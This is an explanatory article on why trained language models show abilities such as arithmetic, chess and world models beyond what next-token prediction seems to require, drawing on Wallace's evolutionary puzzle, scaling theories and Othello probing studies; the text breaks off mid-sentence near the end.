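# Capabilities of trained neural networks that exceed what their training objective required

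## Wallace's puzzle and its counterpart in machine learning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given all the text before it. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to improve these predictions over an enormous body of writing. Although training scores only the predictions, the resulting models also do arithmetic, play chess, write working programs and form internal representations of the situations a text describes. Researchers have proposed that these additional abilities are byproducts of compressing the data, that they come from the variety of the data, or that they come from training in which models compete against opponents that improve along with them.

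The choice between these explanations matters for AI safety because training may affect a model's capabilities and its dispositions differently. A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone prompts or trains it to try. Its dispositions are what it tends to do or aim at, given what it can do, and a disposition is aligned if it leads the model to act as its developers or users intend. If general capabilities appear wherever training is long and varied enough, but aligned dispositions appear only where training aims at them specifically, then further training could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the capabilities arise.

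Biologists have argued over an older form of the question for more than 150 years. Alfred Russel Wallace (1823–1913), who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, asked how a process that preserves only useful variations could have given human beings a capacity for mathematics long before anyone did any. Few scientists accept his answer that a higher intelligence intervened, but they still take the puzzle seriously, and the replies to it correspond fairly closely to current explanations of language models' capabilities.

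### Wallace's argument

Wallace first made the argument in 1869, at the end of a review of works by the geologist Charles Lyell. He expanded it the next year into an essay, and in 1889 he restated it, with the mathematical faculty at its centre, in a book-length defence of Darwin's theory. Its steps are these:

1. Natural selection gives an organism only what is useful to it at the time, and only in proportion to the use.
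2. Foraging peoples, and prehistoric people before them, had no use for higher mathematics.
3. They nevertheless had the capacity for it.
4. Therefore something besides natural selection produced the capacity.

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace starts from Darwin's premise that natural selection improves a being only as much as it needs to survive competition with its fellows. An organ that was useless to its owner, or did far more than its owner needed, would therefore be evidence of some other cause. The clearest evidence would be a trait that was useless or harmful when it appeared but became essential much later, because a breeder working towards a planned result produces the same pattern.

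Wallace supported the second premise in 1870 by arguing that the daily life of foragers required about as much forethought as that of wolves, foxes and apes. In 1889 he added historical examples. He argued that the Greeks beat off the Persians through training and patriotism, with no help from their few mathematicians, and that the Romans' engineering skill did not save them from conquerors who had almost none. His picture of foraging life has held up poorly. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) cites Yanomamö hunters who find an occupied armadillo burrow by the insects at its mouth, smoke it, seal the other exits and locate the animal by twirling a knotted vine down the hole and listening for the knot through the ground.

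Wallace based the third premise on skull measurements. He put the average brain sizes of apes, foragers and Europeans in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. The brains of foragers and Europeans therefore differed by about a sixth, while he thought that "a thousand to one" would understate the difference between a good mathematician and someone who counts only to three or five. If brain size measures mental power, he reasoned, foragers must leave most of theirs unused. The ranking of peoples behind these figures belongs to Victorian race science and deserves no credence. The premise holds without it because people from any society can learn mathematics if someone teaches them, as Pinker also accepts. Wallace came close to this better version of the premise in 1889, when he discussed reports that Australians whose languages had no words for high numbers could keep an accurate count to 100 or more. He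 took such reports as further evidence of a faculty that usefulness alone could not have produced.

The 1889 version added an argument from variation. Traits that selection maintains, such as running speed or sharp eyesight, vary within narrow limits because selection removes individuals who fall far short. Wallace estimated that they range from about 80 to 120 around an average of 100. By contrast, he thought that fewer than one person in a hundred had real mathematical talent, and that the best exceeded the ordinary by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. This is decent evidence that selection did not act on mathematical talent as such, but much weaker evidence that selection played no part in producing it, because selection would not control a side effect of some other trait either, and the side effect could vary just as widely.

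Wallace concluded that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man", much as human breeders had produced the dray-horse and the Guernsey cow. He allowed that this view might be wrong but held that the difficulties would still remain. Darwin praised Wallace's review of Lyell in a letter to him of 14 April 1869, but differed "grievously" with him about man and saw no need for any additional cause.

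### Three naturalistic replies

A reply that keeps to natural causes has to reject one of the premises. The oldest such reply rejects the first, because selection can produce a trait without selecting for it. Such a trait is a byproduct, meaning that it exists because it comes with something that was selected for. Darwin thought it not improbable that powers such as forming general concepts were incidental results of other advanced faculties. The German biologist August Weismann called talents to some extent a byproduct of a mind highly developed in all directions. Wallace quoted him in 1889 and answered that this hardly accounted for faculties so peculiar. A century later the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the brain to a computer that a factory installs to keep its accounts. Because of how it works, the computer can also do many things the factory didn't buy it for. Wallace knew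 that traits can come tied together. He considered and rejected this explanation for the hairlessness of human skin, but he did not raise it for the brain. His objection to Weismann still has some force, because it is easy to call anything without a known use a byproduct. The explanation is convincing only when someone can say what structure was selected and why it should produce this particular ability.

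Another reply is that early humans needed their intelligence to deal with other people. In the 1970s the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noticed a puzzle like Wallace's among apes, which reason impressively in laboratories but seem to need little of that skill to find food. He proposed that the demanding part of their lives was dealing with one another. The biologist Richard Alexander extended the idea to humans, arguing that once our ancestors had mastered most other dangers, the chief threat to any group of people was another group. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of explanations of human evolution, lists a closely related idea, the Machiavellian-intelligence hypothesis, and defines it by the mental demands of manipulation, alliance and deception within groups. In all these proposals, unlike explanations by climate or diet, the problem grows with the ability to solve it. A slightly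 cleverer rival makes it useful to be cleverer still, so there is no fixed level of need at which selection would stop. Wallace had already granted that justice and benevolence could spread because they helped one tribe prevail over another, but he set apart the ideas of number and form as faculties that "do not regard our fellow men". He seems to have been right to separate them, since competition may explain a powerful mind, but it takes a further step to explain why a mind that evolved to outwit rivals can also do geometry.

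A changing environment could also have made general ability useful. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, the savanna hypothesis attributes human traits such as tool use to a single event, the spread of open grassland. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts argued instead that human ancestors lived through repeated, irregular swings between habitats, which favoured those who could cope with conditions no recent ancestor had met. He called this variability selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a more general thesis, that the function of cognition is to enable an organism to deal with complexity in its environment. Both arguments amend Wallace's second premise. Wallace considered one habitat at a time, and no single habitat requires a general reasoner. A long series of different habitats may require one, if a general mechanism takes fewer resources than a separate instinct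 for each. This reply is limited, because no change in climate ever required anyone to solve a quadratic equation.

Pinker's reply to Wallace draws on more than one of these lines. His first hypothesis is that humans evolved to fill what John Tooby and Irven DeVore had called the cognitive niche. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, speed and armour, which change only over many generations. Humans overcome these defences by cooperating and by reasoning about cause and effect, and can devise a new trap within a lifetime. Foragers therefore had plenty of use for mental models of objects, forces, living things and other minds. His second hypothesis is that the mind can apply the patterns in these models to new subjects and combine the results, which gives it the basic elements of scientific thought. His evidence comes from language, in which a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul,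 an inheritance goes to Fred and a meeting goes from 3:00 to 4:00. The shared wording reflects a shared logic, since whatever has moved from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X, whether it is a messenger, an inheritance or a meeting. Position in space behaves like the value of a variable, and force like causation.

As evidence, Pinker cites children's errors, such as a request for reading "behind the dinner", and experiments in which spatial tasks interfere with thinking about time and possession. These support a link between spatial and abstract thought, but they do not show that the link is enough for mathematics. He also argues that there is less to explain, because people do not take readily to abstract reasoning. He notes that in most times and places exact arithmetic has consisted of "one", "two" and "many", and that the rest takes schooling. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in the blog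 post *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), reads the whole account as a byproduct explanation. That reading is fair for mathematics, because in Pinker's account selection built the parts and mathematics came from using them on something else.

A rival account gives less credit to the individual mind. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that people of fairly modest intelligence can reach results no single genius could, by inventing, copying and selecting ideas over generations. Its examples range from the paper clip to the processing of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible only after long leaching and toasting. Any cyanide left behind can do serious harm over time, even in amounts too small to taste. Mathematics fits this account well. Wallace remarked in 1889 that the mathematical faculty flourished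 only after decimal notation, algebra and printing were available. The account is also relevant to language models, because they learn from the written record of this accumulated culture.

### Training a language model

Before training begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and represents each as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. Numbers called parameters control these operations. A large model has many billions of parameters, which start out essentially random and come to store everything the model learns in training.

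Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. It copies more content from positions whose keys match the query better. In a sentence that begins "The keys that Maria left on the table", attention can bring the plural "keys" forward to the position where the model predicts "was" or "were". The second part transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

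Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token at 1/8 costs three. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text, because people do not write predictably enough.

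Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For a small batch of text it works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the list of responses and η for the size of the step. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The formula has no term for arithmetic, chess or truth.

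Training stages after pretraining change the objective. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as writing a proof, a program or a reply to a user, and a checker, a human judge or another model scores each attempt. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An ability that appears at this stage is less puzzling if the score rewards it directly, so the puzzle is greatest for pretraining.

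### The puzzle restated

Wallace's argument can be restated for neural networks almost word for word. Gradient descent favours only changes that lower the loss. Predicting ordinary text does not seem to require the ability to play chess from an unfamiliar position or to debug a new program, yet pretrained models have such abilities to some degree. So something besides the loss must have produced them.

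Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion here, because the history of the parameters is known. They began as random numbers, and gradient descent made every change after that. Developers are a designing intelligence, like Wallace's breeder, since they choose the network, the data and the objective, often hoping for general ability. But they do not write chess into the parameters, and their hopes are not part of the loss, so their involvement does not explain the mechanism. An earlier step in the argument must therefore be wrong. The second is an obvious candidate, because the training text already contains chess games and code, and the evolutionary replies suggest other candidates.

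| Reply to Wallace | How it explains the surplus | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Byproduct | Selection favoured one structure, and other abilities came with it | Compression: mechanisms that encode the data in fewer bits also serve other tasks |
| Varied environments | Changing conditions favoured general methods over fixed responses | Varied data: many different problems favour methods that work across them |
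| Social competition | Rivals who improve keep raising the level of ability that pays | Competitive training: opponents improve along with the model |

The comparison has limits, since natural selection and gradient descent change different things in different ways, and some rows match better than others. Compression is the closest match because the loss is itself a count of bits, so a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. The match is looser for varied data. A forager's descendants moved into new habitats one after another over thousands of generations, whereas a model in pretraining is usually trained on law, cookery and computer code mixed together in the same batch, so a method that works for only one of these subjects has to share parameters with methods for the others from the start.

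Pretraining has no real counterpart to competition, because the text is fixed before training starts and does not become harder to predict as the model improves. Self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, does involve rivals, as do other kinds of reinforcement learning that pit one model against another. On the social account, rivals keep the demand for ability rising, and reinforcement learning on a fixed set of mathematics problems provides a score but no rival.

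## What next-token prediction does and does not require

The restated puzzle assumes that predicting ordinary text does not require chess or debugging. Whether that is true depends on what "require" means, because an ability can exceed the training objective in at least four ways:

- It is unintended if the developers did not set out to produce it.
- It is unneeded for the next token if a model could predict the token immediately ahead just as well without it.
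- It is dispensable if a model could reach the same average loss without it, for instance by predicting something else slightly better.
- It is absent from the data if the training text contains no instance of it.

When people remark that a model learned only to predict the next word and yet can add, they have usually shown only that the ability was unintended, and even that is less true than it used to be. Arithmetic and coding were more or less a bonus in early language models, but developers now collect mathematics and code for pretraining because they want those abilities.

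| Ability | Unintended? | Unneeded for the next token? | Dispensable? | Absent from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | In early models | No, where the next token is the answer to a sum | Yes, because sums are a small part of the text | Addition is present, but many particular sums are absent |
| Chess | Mostly | No, where the next token is a move in a recorded game | Yes, because game records are a small part of the text | Games are present, but many positions are absent |
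| Coding | In early models | Often, because syntax and nearby names settle many tokens | Not basic coding, if code is a large part of the text; unusual debugging skills are | Programs are present, but a newly specified program is absent |
| World models | Mostly | It varies with the context | Yes, for facts that rarely affect the wording | Descriptions of the world are present, but the model's representation of it is not |

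Strong chess players choose moves by looking ahead, so a model that looks ahead will predict their moves better. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses this example to show that training on immediate predictions can still reward thinking about the future. World models are hard to classify in the last column, since no text contains a network's internal representations. But networks trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello form a representation of the board, so what matters is whether the text contains enough information to reconstruct the underlying state.

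### The loss and its minimum

The cross-entropy loss has two parts. If P is the true distribution of the next token in some context and Q is the distribution that the model predicts, the expected loss is

H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P), the entropy, is the uncertainty that remains for a predictor who knows P exactly. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits that the model's errors add to the average loss, and it is zero only if Q equals P. Training can reduce only the divergence. For tosses of a fair coin, the entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives heads a probability of 3/4 has an average loss of about 1.21 bits per toss, so its divergence is about 0.21 bits.

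This settles what the best predictions are, but it leaves open what a model must keep track of in order to make them. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a theorem about that. It starts from a finite set of world states, meaning hidden facts on which the wording of a text can depend, and an encoding that gives each state a code. If two states share a code, the model treats them alike. When the model makes the best predictions its codes allow, its loss is

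L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + E_c [ Σₓ πₓ JSₓ(c) ].

Here p is the encoding, Y the next token, C the context and W the world state. The first term is the next-token entropy that remains even when the true state is known. The second term is the excess loss, averaged over training contexts c. In it, πₓ is the probability of the states with code x, and JSₓ(c) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of those states, which measures how far they differ from their average. This divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the excess loss is zero exactly when the model gives different codes to any two world states whose next-token distributions differ in some training context.

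Suppose a story has established whether a lamp is on or off, and the two are equally likely. After the words "The room was", the next word is "bright" nine times in ten if the lamp is on and "dark" nine times in ten if it is off. A model that tracks the lamp has a loss of 0.47 bits on that word, which is the entropy of the word given the lamp's state. A model that represents both states identically can do no better than even odds, for a loss of 1 bit. The difference of 0.53 bits is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-word distributions. If the next word depends on the lamp in only one context in a thousand, the average excess loss shrinks to 0.00053 bits per token, but it is still above zero, so an optimal model tracks the lamp. If the next word never depends on the lamp in training, a model can ignore the lamp without increasing its loss, even if users will later want to know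 about it.

At the optimum, then, a model must keep every distinction that affects the training text. Real models stop well short of the optimum, and Dalla Riva says explicitly that the theorem describes the target of training, not what gradient descent reaches. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its codes. A model may represent a state well but still fail to work out what follows from it in the time available. Dalla Riva calls the resulting loss the decoding gap, and the theorem puts no limit on it.

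An extension of the theorem covers training that adds a penalty of β for each bit of information the codes carry about the world. A distinction is then worth keeping only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds. The lamp's state is one bit of information, so a model should stop tracking it once β exceeds 0.00053. Gradient descent has no such explicit penalty, and nobody has established how closely its bias toward simple solutions resembles one. If it does resemble one, models should first lose the distinctions that save the fewest bits. Dalla Riva counts mathematical validity and the correctness of code among the distinctions that only weakly affect the next token, which is a reason to expect that models won't learn either reliably from pretraining alone.

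### Sums, games and programs in the text

One reply to this puzzle is that the training objective did require these capabilities. The training text contains sums, so a model that predicts the text well has to do sums. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an input such as "17 + 34 = __", and adds that a model can learn to summarize by predicting what comes after "In summary". Similarly, predicting records of chess games gives a model practice at chess, and predicting working programs gives it practice at programming.

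Prediction can also teach a model a distinction that nobody has labelled. Dalla Riva trained small transformers on source code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and varied how much of the training code had its brackets left in. None of the code was marked as valid or invalid. The test compared how well the models predicted correct code and the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets predicted both about equally well, with a difference of −0.002. The difference rose to 0.46 in favour of correct code when a tenth of the training code had brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. Shuffling also puts brackets next to unusual symbols, so the test does not show that the models tracked the number of open brackets, but it does show that they became sensitive to structure through prediction alone.

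The deflationary reply seems right about where the pressure comes from, but it does not explain why a model learns a method when it could learn a list of answers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so any corpus contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sums. A large enough model could in principle memorize that fraction and remain unable to add anything else. Explaining why it might learn the method instead requires something like description length, the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data with its help. The reply also cannot account for an ability if the training text contains no task of that kind. Researchers can test whether such abilities occur by using models trained only on historical text.

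### Prediction beyond human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the training task is harder than being a human, since perfect prediction would require more than any human can do. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. Predicting the primes after seeing only the product requires factoring it. Similarly, scientists can write the results section of a paper by reporting what they observed, but a model has to predict those results. People may also spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

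Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and is about to name the culprit. Predicting that name requires understanding the clues. Sutskever argued from this that a model understands a text better as its predictions become more accurate, and that in the process it learns a representation of whatever produced the text.

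Both are right that the loss has no ceiling at human ability. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post mostly agreed, but some objected to inferring the system's ability from the task's difficulty, since the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to the loss that a particular network can reach. The prime numbers illustrate this objection. If each line gives the smaller prime first, the product determines the primes that follow, so their entropy is zero and all of the model's loss on them is divergence. But a model can read the product perfectly and still be unable to factor it in the computation available, in which case the loss is entirely a decoding gap. Gradient descent also has little partial progress to build on, because half of a factoring method predicts the digits of a large prime hardly better than no method at all.

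The novel gives a model a much weaker incentive to deduce the culprit than it first appears to. If six suspects seem equally likely, the model's loss on the culprit's name is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and it incurs this loss only once in the book, because the name is easy to predict after the revelation. If the author has withheld the decisive clue, no model can reduce even that loss. Following who knows what, and who wants what, reduces loss on many more pages than the final deduction does. The example is therefore better support for Sutskever's claim that prediction rewards understanding of ordinary human affairs than for a claim about superhuman detectives. Sutskever was less confident in a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, in which he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

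### The value of a rare skill

Rare tokens can matter in training even when they barely change the average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that being able to add lowers a model's loss by 6 bits on each such token. The average loss falls by 0.00006 bits per token, too little to see on a plot. But 10 trillion tokens of training text would contain 100 million such answers, for a total saving of 600 million bits. A batch of 4 million tokens would contain about 40 of them. Their gradients push the parameters in a roughly consistent direction from one batch to the next, while much of the influence of unrelated tokens cancels out.

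Training can directly reward an ability that a model does not need in order to reach a given loss. A model that cannot add could match the loss of one that can by predicting everything else better by 0.00006 bits per token. A low loss is therefore poor evidence for any particular narrow ability. But gradient descent keeps making changes that lower the loss rather than stopping at a certain value, and learning to add is one such change, whatever else the model has learned.

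Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of why the loss falls so regularly as models and datasets grow. They supposed that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If every skill saves about the same number of bits each time it is used, this is also the order of their contribution to the loss. Now let the k-th most common skill have a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), so that a few skills are very common and a long tail of them are rare. After the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is

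L − E ∝ Σ k^−(1+α), summed over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α,

where E is the loss that no model can remove. With α = 0.1, for example, a network that learns ten times as many skills removes only about a fifth of the remaining loss. Larger networks have room for more skills, and larger datasets contain enough examples of rarer ones, so the loss falls smoothly with either. A single skill can still appear suddenly, since it makes up so little of the total. In this theory arithmetic needs no explanation of its own. It has a place somewhere down the list, and a model acquires it when training gets that far.

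Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. For language models, they used gradients to sort predictions into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory requires. Later work has kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned the order in which models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. It proposes the Domino model, in which networks learn skills one after another. This model fits some published results better but fails in some cases. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that skills depend on one another. Language models tend to learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and broad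 training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

If skills share components, a model may learn an uncommon task early because it has already learned most of the components from common tasks. This is closer to Pinker's account of mathematics than to a list of separately rewarded skills. The theory also implies a limit on what more training can do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which derives the same law, points out that repeating a fixed body of text adds no new rare skills to learn, so the number of skills depends on the amount of distinct text as well as the number of parameters.

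### Traces of the objective in trained models

If models learn common skills first, they should do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. McCoy and colleagues tested this and a related prediction, that models do better when the correct answer is likely text. They gave 11 tasks to five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0). Most of the tasks can be solved by a simple procedure that works regardless of how probable the answer is. Examples include reversing a list of words and decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter stands for another a fixed number of places away in the alphabet.

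The answer's probability made a large difference. GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 correctly 51% of the time when the message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. Its accuracy at reversing word order fell from 97% to 53%, and at swapping each article with the word before it from 83% to 2%. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

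P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so in principle P(output), the probability of the message on its own, should not affect the decoding. But when a model is slightly unsure of the decoding, it tends to choose the more natural of several possible sentences. For example, GPT-4 wrote that some names were "changed" for security reasons when the correct decoding was "chanted".

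Task frequency mattered at least as much. Online forums commonly use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare and no harder. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did reasonably well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

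These results fit the deflationary reply, since ability follows practice so closely. But GPT-4 decoded some jumbled sentences that are very unlikely to appear in any corpus, so memory alone does not explain the ability. The probability of the input also had little or no effect on most tasks, with the clear exception of giving public figures' birthdays, which a model can only recall. GPT-4 seems to have learned a decoding skill that worked for new messages but not for new shifts, while a person who could decode the same messages could normally handle new shifts too. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so even then not all language models had this limit.

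These percentages are out of date, and they come from plain requests for an answer. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable cases are harder for models, not that they are impossible. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on almost all the tasks, and prompts to reason step by step substantially raised its accuracy on ciphers. Neither change removed the advantage of common tasks and probable answers. McCoy and colleagues also observed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. Later models commonly reason at length and run code, so their accuracy on these tasks should be far higher. The bias may persist, but it is hard to measure when a model makes few errors.

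McCoy and colleagues compare such errors to human back pain, which biologists attribute in part to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who go further, and say a language model is "just" a next-token predictor that does not really do arithmetic, confuse what shaped a system with what the system does. Survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but people doing a sum are not thinking about either. He adds that brains, too, learn largely by predicting what they will sense next, so a child learns to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He admits that this is a simplification, and his main point does not depend on it.

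His best example is a task that consists only of next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents its position in the line along a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and makes the necessary comparison by rotating such curves. No one could have worked this out from the loss formula. The distinction is sound, and it undermines any argument that infers what a model can or cannot be doing directly from its training objective. But it doesn't show that a particular model adds by a general method. To find that out, researchers have to examine the mechanism or test the model on unfamiliar cases. GPT-4's failure on uncommon shifts would count against a general method for ciphers whatever objective the model had been trained on.

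## How training builds features that the next token does not need

A trained model often computes things that make no difference to the token it is about to predict. In "The keys that Maria left on the table were rusty", the plural in "keys" doesn't affect the next word, "that", and matters only seven words later, where the verb has to be "were" rather than "was".

A feature is a quantity that a model computes and represents internally, such as whether a noun is plural. Most studies of features examine what they do in the finished model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines which part of the training signal produced them, especially those that an optimal predictor of the next token would not need.

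### Three routes for the training signal

Take one position in a text, such as the word "keys", and one layer of the network. The numbers that the model has computed there are its activations. They feed into the prediction of the next token and, through attention, into predictions at later positions. The parameters that compute them also do the same job everywhere else in the text, because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. Training can therefore shape the activations at "keys" by three routes:

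- Direct learning adjusts the parameters so that the activations at "keys" help to predict "that".
- Pre-caching adjusts them so that the activations at "keys" help to predict later tokens, such as "were", at positions that attend back to "keys".
- Circuit sharing adjusts them for the sake of predictions that do not depend on the activations at "keys" at all. In "The dogs are", for example, the plural helps with the very next word. Training can build a plural detector there, and the same detector then also runs at "keys".

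The decomposition can be written as one equation. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on the prediction made at position j. Let fⱼ be what remains of that gradient when the software treats the activations at position i, in the chosen layer, as a fixed constant, so that no signal can pass through them. Then

Σⱼ gⱼ = (gᵢ − fᵢ) + Σ (gⱼ − fⱼ) + Σⱼ fⱼ,

where the middle sum covers only the positions j after i, since attention looks backwards and earlier predictions cannot depend on position i. The left side is the whole gradient. On the right, the bracket is direct learning, the middle sum is pre-caching and the last sum is circuit sharing. The equation holds by construction, because every f that it subtracts comes back in the last sum. It doesn't show that any particular feature arises by any particular route, but it allows researchers to measure how much each route contributes.

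### Switching two of the routes off

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on two artificial tasks in which they knew what a model had to compute. In the Majority task, each example starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens repeat the most frequent of these, or are drawn from the tied tokens if there is a tie. Tracking which token is most frequent doesn't help predict the next token until the end of the random part, because the tokens before then are chosen at random.

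Conditioned Majority is a harder task, in which the second half of the sequence consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. The natural solution uses one attention layer to mark each token that comes directly after an "A" and a second layer to count the marked tokens. A mark never helps the model predict the token immediately after the marked one.

The experimenters switched off pre-caching with myopic training, which Wilson Wu, John Xavier Morris and Lionel Levine introduced in 2024 along with the term "pre-caching". In myopic training, the model can still attend to earlier positions, but the loss at a later position cannot change how the model computes the earlier activations. The experimenters switched off circuit sharing by giving the model one set of parameters for the first half of each example and another for the second half. The table gives the average accuracy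 on the first token of the second half, over ten training runs.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| No circuit sharing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.76 |

A model can still solve Majority without pre-caching because a single attention step can count the raw tokens when the answer is due. It can't solve Conditioned Majority this way, because that task requires marks that only pre-caching trains the model to produce.

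The experimenters also trained probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that read a feature from a model's activations. During the random half, probes read the leading token and the marks least reliably in models that had neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing, and restoring either route improved the readings. The two routes can therefore produce features that are useless for the next token, at least in two-layer models. In models trained normally on Conditioned Majority, however, no route clearly dominated. Rofin and colleagues suspect that these models had found a shortcut instead of the expected two-step solution.

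### Reading the board from an Othello model

The best-known example of such features comes from Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the whole arrangement of discs, but a game record lists only the squares where the players placed them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million such records. The moves were random legal ones, so the model had no strategy to learn, and it was never shown the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether the model had memorized games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained another model on the rest. That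 model's error rate was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as having changed colour. The model's predictions mostly changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

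Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they failed because the model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the label of every disc switches at each turn. With these labels, a linear probe was right about 99.6% of squares. Adding a single vector to the activations could then change how the model recorded a disc, with only 0.10 errors per case. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello, and that their board features were very similar.

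### Evidence that the world models are fragile

A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever produced the data. A readable board is evidence of one, but it does not show whether the model applies the rules consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. In a system with finitely many states, two sequences of moves lead to the same state exactly when every continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other. A coherent model should therefore accept the same set of continuations after sequences that reach the same state, and a different set after sequences that reach different states. Models of games, logic puzzles and street navigation did well on existing tests but much worse on these.

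The navigation model learned from the turn-by-turn directions of 12.6 million New York taxi rides and predicted the next turn with high accuracy. But *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, reports that when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map bore no resemblance to Manhattan. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that some of its streets had physically impossible orientations.

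A follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what models carry over to new tasks. The procedure starts by inventing a task that depends only on the true state, for instance by giving every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune the model on a few examples, which means that they train it a little further on this small dataset, and then look at its answers for other inputs. After repeating this with many random labellings, they compute two scores:

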